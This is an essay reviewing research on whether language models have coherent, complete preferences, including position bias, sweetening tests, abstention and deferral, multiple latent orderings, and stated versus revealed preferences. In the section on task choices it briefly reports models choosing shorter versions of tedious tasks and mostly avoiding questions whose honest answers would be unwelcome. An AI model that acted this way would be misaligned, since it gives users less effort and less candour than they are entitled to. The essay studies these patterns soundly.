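Models often choose an option because of its position. When GPT-4o has no clear favourite, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome has that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging the answers over both orders of the options turns "always A" into an even split, and utility functions then predict the models' other choices better.

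Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o picked the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, whichever option was listed first. At $3,000 it always answered "A". They infer that it was indifferent between the car and $3,000, but a preferential gap would explain these answers equally well.

| Money offered instead of the car | If indifferent at $3,000 | If there is a gap from $2,000 to $5,000 |
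|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $2,500 | Car | No settled choice |
| $3,000 | No settled choice | No settled choice |
| $4,000 | Money | No settled choice |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

The two explanations differ only at $2,500 and $4,000, which the example doesn't include. Testing those amounts would be a sweetening test, provided that GPT-4o reliably takes the larger of two sums. Averaging over the order of the options can't replace this test, because a preferential gap and indifference would both average to 50%.

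In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) count cycles caused by position bias, the habit of picking the option in a particular position, as incoherence, whatever the explanation. Across 20 models, they found that more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation was −0.60 without the models that had strong position biases. For choices between work tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. So more capable models may appear more coherent partly because they have less position bias.

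The effect of option order varies with the question. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) found that position changed the choice rate in all 17 model configurations with usable data. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-4o-mini compared places and gave consistent answers 97% of the time when the order changed. The same review cites questionnaire studies whose results shifted with the language of the prompt and the format of the answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities were similar across seven languages and several phrasings, though preferences between outcomes close in utility could still reverse.

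### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to a sweetening test. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. One series runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the most intense happiness of her life. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator, 20 times each. If a model's values are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often.

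Models ranked the versions of an outcome against each other with 97.3% accuracy, but according to *Incoherent Values?*, only 59.5% of the seven-step series never fell when compared with a fixed alternative. Reasoning before answering helped:

| Model | Series that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

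The largest of the three models wasn't the most coherent, which counts against a simple link between coherence and size. The measure is strict, though, because one small dip makes a series fail.

This test also can't identify gaps. Suppose a model has a gap between a fixed alternative and all seven versions of an outcome. If it always answers "A", it chooses the outcome half the time at every step and passes. If it picks at random, the choice rate falls at some step by chance more than 99% of the time, and the model looks incoherent although its preferences are transitive. To look for gaps, a researcher could check whether the choice rate stays near 50% over several steps, in both orders and with more repetitions. Nobody seems to have published a sweetening test of this kind on a language model's existing preferences. Cullen and colleagues trained models to choose randomly between trajectories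 of different lengths, but that doesn't show which gaps models already have.

### Letting a model abstain or defer

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention by letting 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A forced-choice study would have recorded a preference in all of those cases.

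An answer of "depends" doesn't necessarily mean that a model's preferences are incomplete. Someone who puts truthfulness first in a courtroom and privacy first in a hospital might say "depends" and still have complete preferences over the detailed cases. But some models also stayed neutral when the researchers described detailed dilemmas. Versions of Mistral-3-8B did so almost every time, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly made a choice. Some of this variation may come from how developers train models to answer sensitive questions. The models also faced no penalty for answering neutrally, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti gave their human participants a reason to say "I don't know" only when they meant it.

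Models can also fail to report that two options are unranked. In one experiment in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models received a description of someone's preferences that left certain bundles unranked. The models got every comparison with a definite answer right, but they almost never answered that a comparison between unranked bundles was undecided. These were somebody else's preferences, but a model that can't recognize a gap in a written description may not report gaps in its own preferences. A low rate of abstention would therefore be weak evidence that a model's preferences are complete.

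A deferral test would let a model postpone a choice in exchange for a small penalty. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses Chang's proposal to design machines that stop and wait for human input when they face a hard choice, but there seems to be no published experiment that penalizes a model for waiting. An experimenter would first have to find a penalty that affects the model's choices.

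### Several orderings in one model

A model's answers may form cycles because it ranks the options differently on different occasions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In the car dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

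Chawla and colleagues still found inconsistency when they held the wording and order fixed. They tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a model chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, it chooses X over Z at least 70% of the time. They conclude that no single ranking of the options, with the same kind of noise on every option, can explain the results.

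Their conclusion doesn't apply to Mazeika and colleagues' model, in which some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.125, 0.125 and 15.875. The Thurstonian formula then gives 98% for X over Y, 60% for Y over Z, and only 69% for X over Z. These probabilities violate the condition even though the average utilities put the outcomes in a single order. The athlete cycle is harder to reconcile with a single order. In the Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time, so majority choices can't form a cycle.

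Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own ranking, and assumed that a language model follows one complete ranking at a time. On the car dilemmas, the fit required the equivalent of 3.9 rankings for gpt-oss-20b and one for Gemma 4 31B, but Gemma's choices between jokes required 3.1. One could instead treat the rankings as a multi-utility representation, which would make the language model's preferences incomplete wherever the rankings conflict.

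Either way, the rankings needn't represent values. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings to compare city populations, where there is a correct answer. Models are also inconsistent when they estimate other people's preferences. If a model says a woman would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also say she would pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function faithfully summarizes such answers.

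### Stated preferences and choices in tasks

Models in these experiments don't receive what they choose, so many researchers compare stated preferences with choices in more realistic settings. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios and calls the decisions revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios are still hypothetical.

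In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, a model had to start the task it chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often if the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. When offered one of these and an otherwise similar question, they chose the unwelcome one about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the task gives a model a reason to choose what it really prefers. This argument works for people, who care how they spend their time, but for a model it assumes part of what the experiment is meant to show. The design is still an advance, because it measures choices that the model has to act on.

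Language models' stated preferences predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) finds that these preferences reliably predict the advice models give. On a question-answering benchmark, two models were slightly more accurate when the question involved something they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The paper found no effect on complex agentic tasks.

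*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes another experiment, which offered models outcomes they had said they preferred in return for better writing. The incentives didn't seem to improve the writing, but an instruction to make the best possible effort did, so the models were able to write better.

The mismatch between models' stated values and their choices in dilemmas depends partly on the question format. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers about values, the rank correlation between stated values and forced choices rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 for one large Llama model. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained.

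### What a consistent pattern shows about goals

For a behaviourist, consistent choices are enough to attribute preferences to a model. Wang and colleagues use "preference" for a stable disposition to choose, and Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had preference orders. Both uses fit the view that preferences are patterns in choice. Mazeika and colleagues make the stronger claim that models have internal values that guide their choices, which requires something closer to mentalism.

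Simple statistical models could predict an outcome's fitted utility from a language model's internal activity, and they did so better for larger language models. This shows that the activity contains information about utility, but not that this information causes the language model's choices. A language model that had learned which outcomes people usually welcome might carry the same information. Researchers could test whether the information causes the choices by altering that activity and checking whether the choices change as predicted.

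Consistent answers needn't express the model's own goals either. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities when answering as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for its answers as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. A short instruction can therefore greatly change the utilities a model produces. Its answers without such an instruction might reflect lasting goals, or the character that its developers trained it to play by default.

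As with Romeo's choice, a model's recommendation of an unnecessary medical test could reflect either its values or a mistaken belief. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then find the loss function that would best explain the decision. This helps only if the decision depends on the stated probabilities.

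A preference order that predicts a model's choices across different instructions and tasks is better evidence of a goal than consistent answers to one kind of question. It still does not show how far the model would go to pursue that goal. A model might choose to sort the shorter of two lists whenever it is offered the choice, yet sort the longer one carefully when told to and never try to avoid the work.
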